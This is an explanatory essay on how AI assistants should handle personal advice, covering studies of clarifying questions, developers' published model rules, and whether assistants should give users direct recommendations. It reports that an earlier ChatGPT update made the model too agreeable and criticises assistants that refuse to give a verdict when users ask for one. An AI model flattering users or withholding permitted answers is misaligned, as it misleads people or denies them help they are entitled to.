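People thought the questions made the assistant more useful, but not enough to choose it over ordinary Gemini next time. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were also longer, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. People may have been more interested, or the extra turns may just have come from answering the questions.

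Google built the assistant and ran the study, which measured people's opinions, not the accuracy of the information. The assistant that asked questions also showed its answers in a separate column, so the layout may explain some of the difference. The study is a poor test of privacy concerns, because everyone in it had agreed to discuss a health question with an AI, and Google excluded questions about mental health.

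Google Research's *SymptomAI* later examined the accuracy of another assistant, which asks follow-up questions about symptoms and then lists likely diagnoses. According to Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026), 13,917 people talked to experimental assistants in this project through the Fitbit app. Clinicians who read some of the conversations, without knowing who had written each list, preferred SymptomAI's diagnoses to those of other clinicians. This suggests that an assistant can use people's answers well. But the other clinicians worked from the same answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the questions helped.

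### How many questions will people answer?

The first round of interviews suggests that people seeking a diagnosis will put up with at least four rounds of questions. People shopping for a product may answer more. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product they wanted. People probably find it easier to describe a product than to say how they would feel about living apart from a partner, so an adviser should expect less patience and perhaps more wrong answers.

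People may also tolerate many questions while answering few. Sayres and colleagues reproduce a conversation with a 40-year-old man who asked about the normal range for platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. The assistant asked three questions in every reply, and he answered at most one each time. It asked in its first reply whether he took any medicines, but he didn't mention hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts, until his fourth answer. It asked about bleeding or bruising in four replies in a row, and he never answered. It also told him that his count was rising, and he had to correct it.

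If people answer one question per message, the assistant should put the most important one first, or ask only that one. Another prototype, talking to someone whose eyes watered in front of the television, asked one question at a time: whether their eyes felt gritty, when it happened, whether they blinked less, and whether they wore contact lenses. It then suggested dry eyes. The person hadn't noticed how often they blinked, and apologised, so people may not know the answer even to a single, clear question.

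### What search engines have learned

Search engines asked clarifying questions before chatbots did, usually in a box above the results that people can ignore. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, varied the quality of those questions for 89 people doing web searches. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A poor one was about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People clicked on an answer to about 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

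| Questions shown during the search | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average length of search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds |
| One every time, including poor ones | 3.17 | 102 seconds |

People who saw only good questions spent longer searching but found correct results about a fifth faster than people who saw none. When a question appeared with every search, people found correct results more slowly. The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence because individual ratings varied by more than a point and the paper marks none of the differences in satisfaction as statistically significant.

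Other research broadly agrees. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found that good questions improved both performance and satisfaction. Poor and mediocre questions did harm, so it might be better to ask nothing than to ask a mediocre question. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in searches where people used Bing's question box. But people chose whether to use the box, and those who did may have had easier searches.

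*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefit most. This counts against the usual question about values, "What matters most to you?", which is very generic. Asking the accountant whether she would give up two evenings a week for the 20% rise is more specific, and she can see why the answer matters.

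These results apply only partly to advice. Someone searching for Bellevue can specify which one they mean with one click, while an adviser may need several facts. The person searching also gets results whether or not they answer.

### Questions can make people less careful

The Google and search studies treat satisfaction as a good result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with the advice. The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock, each with fixed requirements. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each failed to meet one.

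People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted a recommendation that broke a requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have revealed these differences in behavior.

People were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the buyer of the smart lock needed it installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they would install it themselves or have someone else do it. A buyer who asks for an installer and gets one might not notice that the installer is coming too late.

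The researchers gave both groups the same number of planted mistakes. In real use, an assistant that has asked good questions should make fewer mistakes, which could outweigh the extra ones people miss. But the accountant should check the advice as carefully after answering five questions as she would after answering none. The assistant could help by repeating her fixed requirements, such as the Friday deadline, next to the recommendation so she can compare them.

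### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules tell models to ask, but leave a lot to the model's judgement. In its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI says they should work to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions and uncertain details. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the document, lists this as a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Users and developers can override guidelines, so the accountant can tell ChatGPT to skip the questions, and a company that builds a product on the model can do the same for all its customers.

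The Model Spec is more concrete about actions. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. The same reasoning could apply to advice, since the accountant may resign because of a recommendation that rests on a wrong assumption. Unlike the user whose files were deleted, though, she can still stop and think before she acts.

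Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, says Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. The accountant's question, "Should I take this job?", is not ambiguous, but it leaves out the information needed to answer it. A model that took the rule literally might therefore not ask her anything.

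The rules also don't guarantee that models will ask questions. Recent models from both companies rarely did when Zhang, Bao and colleagues gave them deliberately vague requests.

### Ask first or answer first?

Whether an assistant should ask before or after it answers depends partly on how many people reply to its questions. Google's interviews give rough reply rates for three designs, and the invented points from the accountant's decision can be used to estimate the value of those rates. Recommending at once scored 2.5 points on average, and recommending after hearing about her partner's job prospects scored 7. Suppose someone who leaves without advice lets the offer lapse and scores 0.

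| Design | People who answered a question | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions first, answer held back | 10 of 10 | 7.0 |
| Immediate answer, questions underneath | 9 of 10 | 6.55 |
| Long answer, questions easy to miss | 1 of 10 | 2.95 |

Where the questions appear on the screen therefore matters far more here than whether they come before the answer. Holding back the answer also looks good only because everyone stayed, in an hour-long session with a researcher watching them use the assistant. If only half of the accountants replied, asking first would score 3.5 points and answering first would score 4.75, because those who left would at least have a recommendation. None of the chatbot experiments here measured how many people abandon an assistant that asks questions, so they don't show which design would do better in ordinary use.

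Google tried to combine the two in its final design. In *Towards better health conversations*, Schaekermann and Sayres (2025) describe an assistant that asks up to three questions per turn in one column, shows its best answer so far in another, and explains how the person's latest reply changed that answer. That would let the accountant see whether her reply about her partner made any difference. In the third round of interviews, six people preferred two columns and four preferred one, but they all wanted the answer to be visible from the start.

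Conditional advice, such as "accept if your partner can find work there", is just as useful when people don't reply, though it can cover only a few facts. Asking one question at a time works better when each question depends on the last answer, as it did with the watery eyes, but every question adds another delay.

### Matching the design to the stakes

None of these studies compared the designs at different stakes, but each design's risks suggest when to use it. When little is at stake, the assistant should answer immediately and state its assumptions. For example, it can give someone who wants a dinner idea a recipe and note that it contains nuts, without first asking about allergies.

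For a decision like the accountant's, the assistant can give a provisional answer along with one or two questions, provided it says clearly what the answer depends on. She has until Friday, and a provisional answer does no harm unless she acts on it before replying. If she is likely to do that, the assistant should withhold the answer and explain what it needs to know.

A provisional answer can cause harm, as a diet plan might for a teenager recovering from anorexia. In such cases the assistant has to ask its question first. In an emergency, it should start with a conditional instruction, such as "If this headache came on suddenly, call an ambulance now", and ask its questions afterwards.

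## What should happen when a user wants to be told what to do?

An assistant should usually answer with a recommendation that the user is free to reject. It should give its reasons, say which facts would reverse the recommendation, and ask what the user disagrees with. People ask chatbots what to do more often than they realise, but when researchers ask them what they want, most choose a mixture of direction and help with their own thinking. The main arguments against telling users what to do are that people readily follow AI advice and that one model may advise millions of them.

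### Asking for a verdict and asking for help

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues draw four such distinctions, one for each kind of task, including the one between a decision-maker and a strategist. They use "oracle" for requests that hand the judgment to the AI. The examples here are invented to fit the accountant.

| Task | Hands over the judgment | Asks for help with judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
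| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my manager trying to push me out?" | Contextualizer: "Why might a manager stop inviting me to meetings?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to move away from my sister?" | Deliberator: "How do people weigh a job against family?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take this job?" | Strategist: "What could I do besides accept or decline?" |
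| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write an email turning the offer down" | Editor: "Make my email to the company more polite" |

The classification is cautious in that it doesn't count a message as a request if it only describes a situation or a feeling, even if the person hopes for an opinion. But it is too broad in treating every request for a draft as handing over judgment, since someone who asks for an email turning down an offer has already decided.

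An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the messages. Two experts who labelled 219 of them agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

### Four years of chat histories

In the WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, requests to interpret or judge something grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for options shrank. When Cheng and colleagues measured these changes against all messages, only the growth in interpretation held up. People choosing what to do asked the AI to choose 44% of the time in WildChat and 45% of the time in ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. In both collections, when people had a question about what something meant or whether it was right, they asked the AI to make the judgment more than 90% of the time. This partly reflects how people talk, since hardly anyone asks a friend for several possible readings of a text message.

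People who know that others will read their chats may write differently, so the researchers also built a tool to analyse people's private ChatGPT or Claude histories and pass on only the labels. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified by regularly using a chatbot for personal matters, and 52 completed the study. Their histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

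The share of their personal questions that asked the AI to make the judgment rose steadily over that time. Requests for drafts don't explain the rise, because they became less common over the last two years. In those years, the odds that a message about work or study asked the AI to decide something rose by about 35% a year, while messages about relationships showed no reliable change.

The early figures are shaky because the first three months contain only 82 messages from three people, while the last three contain 23,714 from all 52. Oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, including factual questions and coding, but the 7.3% is about six messages, so the trend could be chance. Chatbots also changed over those years, so the histories can't show whether people became more willing to hand over decisions or the newer models encouraged them to.

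### What the 52 people thought they were doing

Before they saw the analysis, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI. They put asking it to decide for them fourth, but it was the most frequent use in their histories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most frequent use.

Part of the mismatch may come from the survey's wording. People ranked getting information "to make a judgment" second, while the matching label came second to last in the histories. The survey's phrase would fit many ordinary factual questions, which the classification leaves out. Their low ranking of "Decide what I should do" is harder to explain this way.

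After seeing the results, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. Cheng and colleagues then asked how they would want an AI to respond to personal questions. Of the 52, 6 leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help reaching their own conclusion, and 24 chose an equal balance of the two.

These answers came straight after several screens showing how often each person had asked AI to tell them "what to think or do", and some people may have wanted to distance themselves from that. One donor had felt "a little gross" on seeing it. Another said they ask AI to decide when they are stressed or facing a big decision, then go back to working things out alone once life settles down. A survey taken when people are calm may therefore understate how much they want direction when they need it.

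### Do chatbots invite the question?

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 520 Americans who were unsure about a real decision, such as whether to take a job offer. Half talked to a chatbot. The others talked to an AI model that they believed was another participant. It had instructions to play a person and took varying amounts of time to reply.

| | Talking to an AI | Talking to a supposed human |
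| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle requests, as a share of all messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| People who made at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Oracle requests, as a share of first messages | 29.7% | 26.4% |

The last row shows that the gap in the first message, before the partner had written anything, was small enough to be chance. It widened during the conversation. If people simply expected more authority from a machine, the gap should have been there from the start. The two partners wrote in different styles, so the chatbot's manner may have prompted many of the extra requests. The gap remained when the researchers excluded 68 people who had trouble believing that the supposed human was real.

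A second dataset also suggests that a chatbot's behaviour affects how often people make oracle requests. In a three-week study with 1,015 people, those who talked to a chatbot that flattered or contradicted them made such requests in about 5.5% of their messages, compared with 4.4% for those with a balanced one. The difference is small, but participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots. An assistant that always takes a side may lead people to ask it to do so more often.

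Commercial models also seem to treat users as wanting a quick answer. When Cheng and colleagues had models choose among three possible goals for the user (a fast answer, learning, or working it out alone), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the fast answer for 49 to 58% of requests. Four small open models chose it for at most 8%. The requests had previously received directive replies, so many of the users probably did want an answer.

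The researchers then trained the small models to be less directive and had 198 people compare the new replies with the originals. One group, asked which reply they would prefer, chose the less directive one 46% of the time. The other group, told to imagine wanting to reason about the situation and form their own interpretation, chose it 53% of the time. The shift is in the expected direction, but both figures are close to half. The calculation also seems to treat all 1,980 choices as independent, although each person made ten. And 53% is rather low, since the second group's instructions described the purpose of the new replies.

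### What patients want

Medical researchers have asked people about this for much longer. In a representative survey of 2,765 American adults in 2002, 96% wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% wanted to leave the final decision to the doctor. Women, healthier people and people with more education were more likely to want an active role.

Other surveys give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions.

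- *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a study of about 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, 69% of whom agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor.
- Of 406 outpatients in *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a study in Ethiopia, 83% agreed that the provider should make the important decisions.
- *Kusankha Pamodzi* asked cancer patients in Malawi to choose among three arrangements. Deciding together with the doctor got 70%, leaving it mainly to the doctor got 24%, and deciding mainly by themselves got 6%.

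Researchers asked the American and Ethiopian patients whether they agreed with a statement about leaving decisions to someone else, and people tend to agree with statements. The Malawian patients could pick a middle option, and most did. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, also found that most patients preferred a shared role. Patients more often wanted a passive role when asked about decisions in general than when asked about a specific treatment, so a person's general attitude to being told what to do doesn't reliably predict what they want for a particular decision.

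The same review found that about 60% of patients got the role they wanted, and most of the rest wanted more say than they got. A doctor who assumes that patients want to be told what to do therefore risks the more common mistake, which is giving them too little say.

Illness and self-doubt both make people more likely to delegate decisions. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites evidence that the sicker people are, the less willing they are to make medical decisions. *Shared decision making in surgery* describes breast cancer patients who wanted guidance because they didn't trust their own ability to decide. The patients still felt the decisions were theirs, because they had discussed them with the surgeon and could have refused the recommendation.

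### When a recommendation overrides a preference

The freedom to refuse advice is worth less if people rarely use it. In one experiment, 203 hospital patients with schizophrenia or multiple sclerosis said which of two drugs they would prefer in an imagined case. They then read a made-up recommendation from a doctor for the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the doctor's choice. Those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't.

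The same can happen in real consultations. MDedge reports on men who were asked, just before learning the result of a prostate cancer test, which option they were leaning towards if it was positive. Among 44 who leaned towards active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer instead of treating it straight away, 55% went on to have treatment, compared with 46% of the 119 who had no leaning. The doctor's recommendation strongly influenced the choice, but the researchers found no influence from the patient's leaning. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites research on prostate cancer which found that these recommendations depended mainly on the patient's age and tissue results. These are good medical reasons, but they don't reflect how a man feels about living with an untreated cancer.

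Letting patients form a view first does not seem to stop a doctor's recommendation from swaying them. Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, tested the timing of recommendations with patients who had schizophrenia. According to *Study*, a Fierce Healthcare news report on the work, even late recommendations changed people's minds.

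*The impact of a physician's recommendation* also notes that patients who get no recommendation can end up less satisfied and more uncertain. A doctor who learns more about a patient is less likely to leave them unhappy by recommending the wrong thing, but no less likely to do so by recommending nothing.

### The case for answering

People often let others decide for them without giving up control of their lives. Someone who tells a mechanic to do whatever the car needs has chosen to spend their time on something else. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* makes this argument for medicine, proposing that competent patients may appoint the doctor to decide for them. Because the arrangement is optional, it is no objection that most patients would decline it. On this view, an assistant that refuses to tell a user what to do when asked overrules the user's own choice about how to decide.

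Giving a balanced list can also fail the user. A person who hasn't slept for a week may be unable to weigh six considerations, and will find the list one more task. Someone in danger needs to be told what to do. If a woman asks whether to leave her partner and mentions that he choked her last night, the assistant should not weigh the advantages of staying. It should tell her that she is in serious danger, urge her to get somewhere safe, and tell her how to reach emergency help or a domestic violence service.

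The weak point in the argument is what the person is delegating to. A doctor has examined the patient, has professional duties, and may have to answer for a bad decision. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that no such person is clearly accountable for a chatbot's advice, because responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that runs the product, regulators and the user. Bertina and Shakeri work for an AI company, and their essay offers an argument, not data. Even so, the accountant can appoint a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in her interest, only if the other party can take on that duty.

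Delegation is a choice only if the person knows about it, and most of the 52 donors didn't know how often they asked AI to decide. They typed each question on purpose, so each request may well have been a choice, but they drifted into the habit.

### The case against answering

The first worry is that people will do what the assistant recommends. In the British trial, about three quarters of those advised by GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. In the 520-person experiment, people who made at least one oracle request shifted further on their decision than people who made none. But they may already have been more open to persuasion, and people who were told they were talking to an AI shifted no more than those who were told they were talking to a human.

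A different problem arises when one assistant gives many people the same advice. Suppose 10,000 accountants get offers like hers, 5,000 of the offers are suitable, and half of the accountants would accept without advice. One assistant tells all of them to accept, three quarters follow the advice, and the rest choose as they would have anyway. Then 8,750 accept, and for at least 3,750 of them the offer is unsuitable. If each had asked a different friend, any one friend might have advised just as badly, but some friends would have recommended accepting and others declining, and hospitals would not have lost nearly nine in ten of these accountants at once. Cheng and colleagues warn that uniform choices of this kind could harm society and give a few companies great influence over people's values, but they did not measure either effect.

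However, a company can find a bias in one model and correct it for everybody, while nobody could correct the biases of 10,000 separate friends. The example also depends on the assistant telling everyone the same thing. An assistant that asked about partners and savings would tell different accountants different things, so tailored verdicts threaten variety much less than generic ones.

The last worry is that people who hand over hard decisions will get worse at making them. Cheng and colleagues also raise this worry, but again did not test it.

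### OpenAI's break-up example

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer". Instead, it should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with the person. OpenAI said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

The company had good reasons at the time. It admits in the same statement that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, so the model's verdict would often have repeated what the user was already leaning towards and made it seem more authoritative. A break-up also involves someone who isn't in the conversation, so the assistant has only one side of the story. This second reason is much weaker for a job offer.

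But the rule treats giving an answer as if it were making the decision. A user who hears "From what you've told me, I'd end it" is as free to choose as she was before, provided she can see the reasoning. A lopsided list of pros and cons could steer her just as much as a direct answer. The statement also makes no exception for a user in danger.

OpenAI's later documents put more weight on doing what users ask. The October 2025 *Model Spec* turns as many of its instructions as possible into guidelines, which users can override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. If the break-up rule is a default that users can override, a user who writes "no pros and cons, just tell me" should get an answer. But OpenAI can also set rules for ChatGPT that users can't override, and the August statement doesn't specify which kind this is. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to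 follow instructions because it values human autonomy, and that it doesn't want to be the judge of what is good for society.

OpenAI updated the rules again in August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions false premises, teenagers, and being clear about what a model can and can't do, but not personal decisions.

Newer models don't seem to have become reluctant to answer. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same personal requests to models from several developers, GPT-5.5 gave directive replies more often than any other model family, even to people who had only asked for help thinking. That doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the policy, because the requests included drafts and small matters such as evening plans, and the models may have run without ChatGPT's added instructions.

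### A recommendation that the person can refuse

Suppose a woman's father has dementia and the hospital wants to discharge him on Thursday. The ward suggests a care home, and her brother thinks their father should live with her, which would mean giving up her job. She hasn't slept properly for weeks, and she asks an assistant to just tell her what to do. It could reply:

"I'd ask the ward for a four-week trial in the care home. You're too tired to start doing nights on Thursday, and a trial is easier to undo than leaving your job. I'd say the opposite if your brother would do half the nights. What have I got wrong about your father or you?"

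The first sentence answers her question, and she could act on it without reading further. The reason is based on facts about her own situation, so she can check whether they are right. The condition about her brother tells her which phone call to make. The reply also recommends the option that is easiest to reverse, which matters because this adviser knows so little.

The closing question assumes that the reply contains a mistake, which makes it easier to object. Deferential people will say yes to "Does that sound right?" In the Ethiopian study, 87% of patients agreed that they go along with their provider's advice even when they disagree with it. As with the coin toss, she may also learn from her own reaction. If she feels dread at the words "care home", she has found out something that a list might not have shown her.

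The drug experiment suggests a further rule for when the person has already stated a preference. An assistant that recommends against it should say so and give the fact that justifies the recommendation: "You said you'd rather have him at home, and I'm suggesting otherwise because of the nights." If there is no such fact, and the choice depends only on what the person cares about, the assistant should recommend the option they prefer.

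This approach fits what the surveys found. It gives direction to people who want it, keeps them involved, and lets them refuse, as the breast cancer patients could. It also suits the psychiatric patients interviewed for *Patients' and health professionals' perspectives regarding shared decision making*. They cared more about getting the information than about whether staff offered a recommendation or a set of options, but they tended not to ask for it, so the assistant should volunteer the facts that count against its own advice. None of these studies tested the whole approach with a chatbot, though, and people may follow the first sentence of the answer and skip the rest.

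Some requests need less than this. If the accountant can't choose between two restaurants, the assistant should pick one. Repeated requests may need a different response. Cheng and colleagues worry that a chatbot that will analyse the same dilemma indefinitely can feed rumination. If the woman asks about the care home for the sixth time that night and nothing has changed, more reasons won't help her. The assistant can tell her that its answer is the same because no new fact has come up, and that she could ring the ward in the morning.
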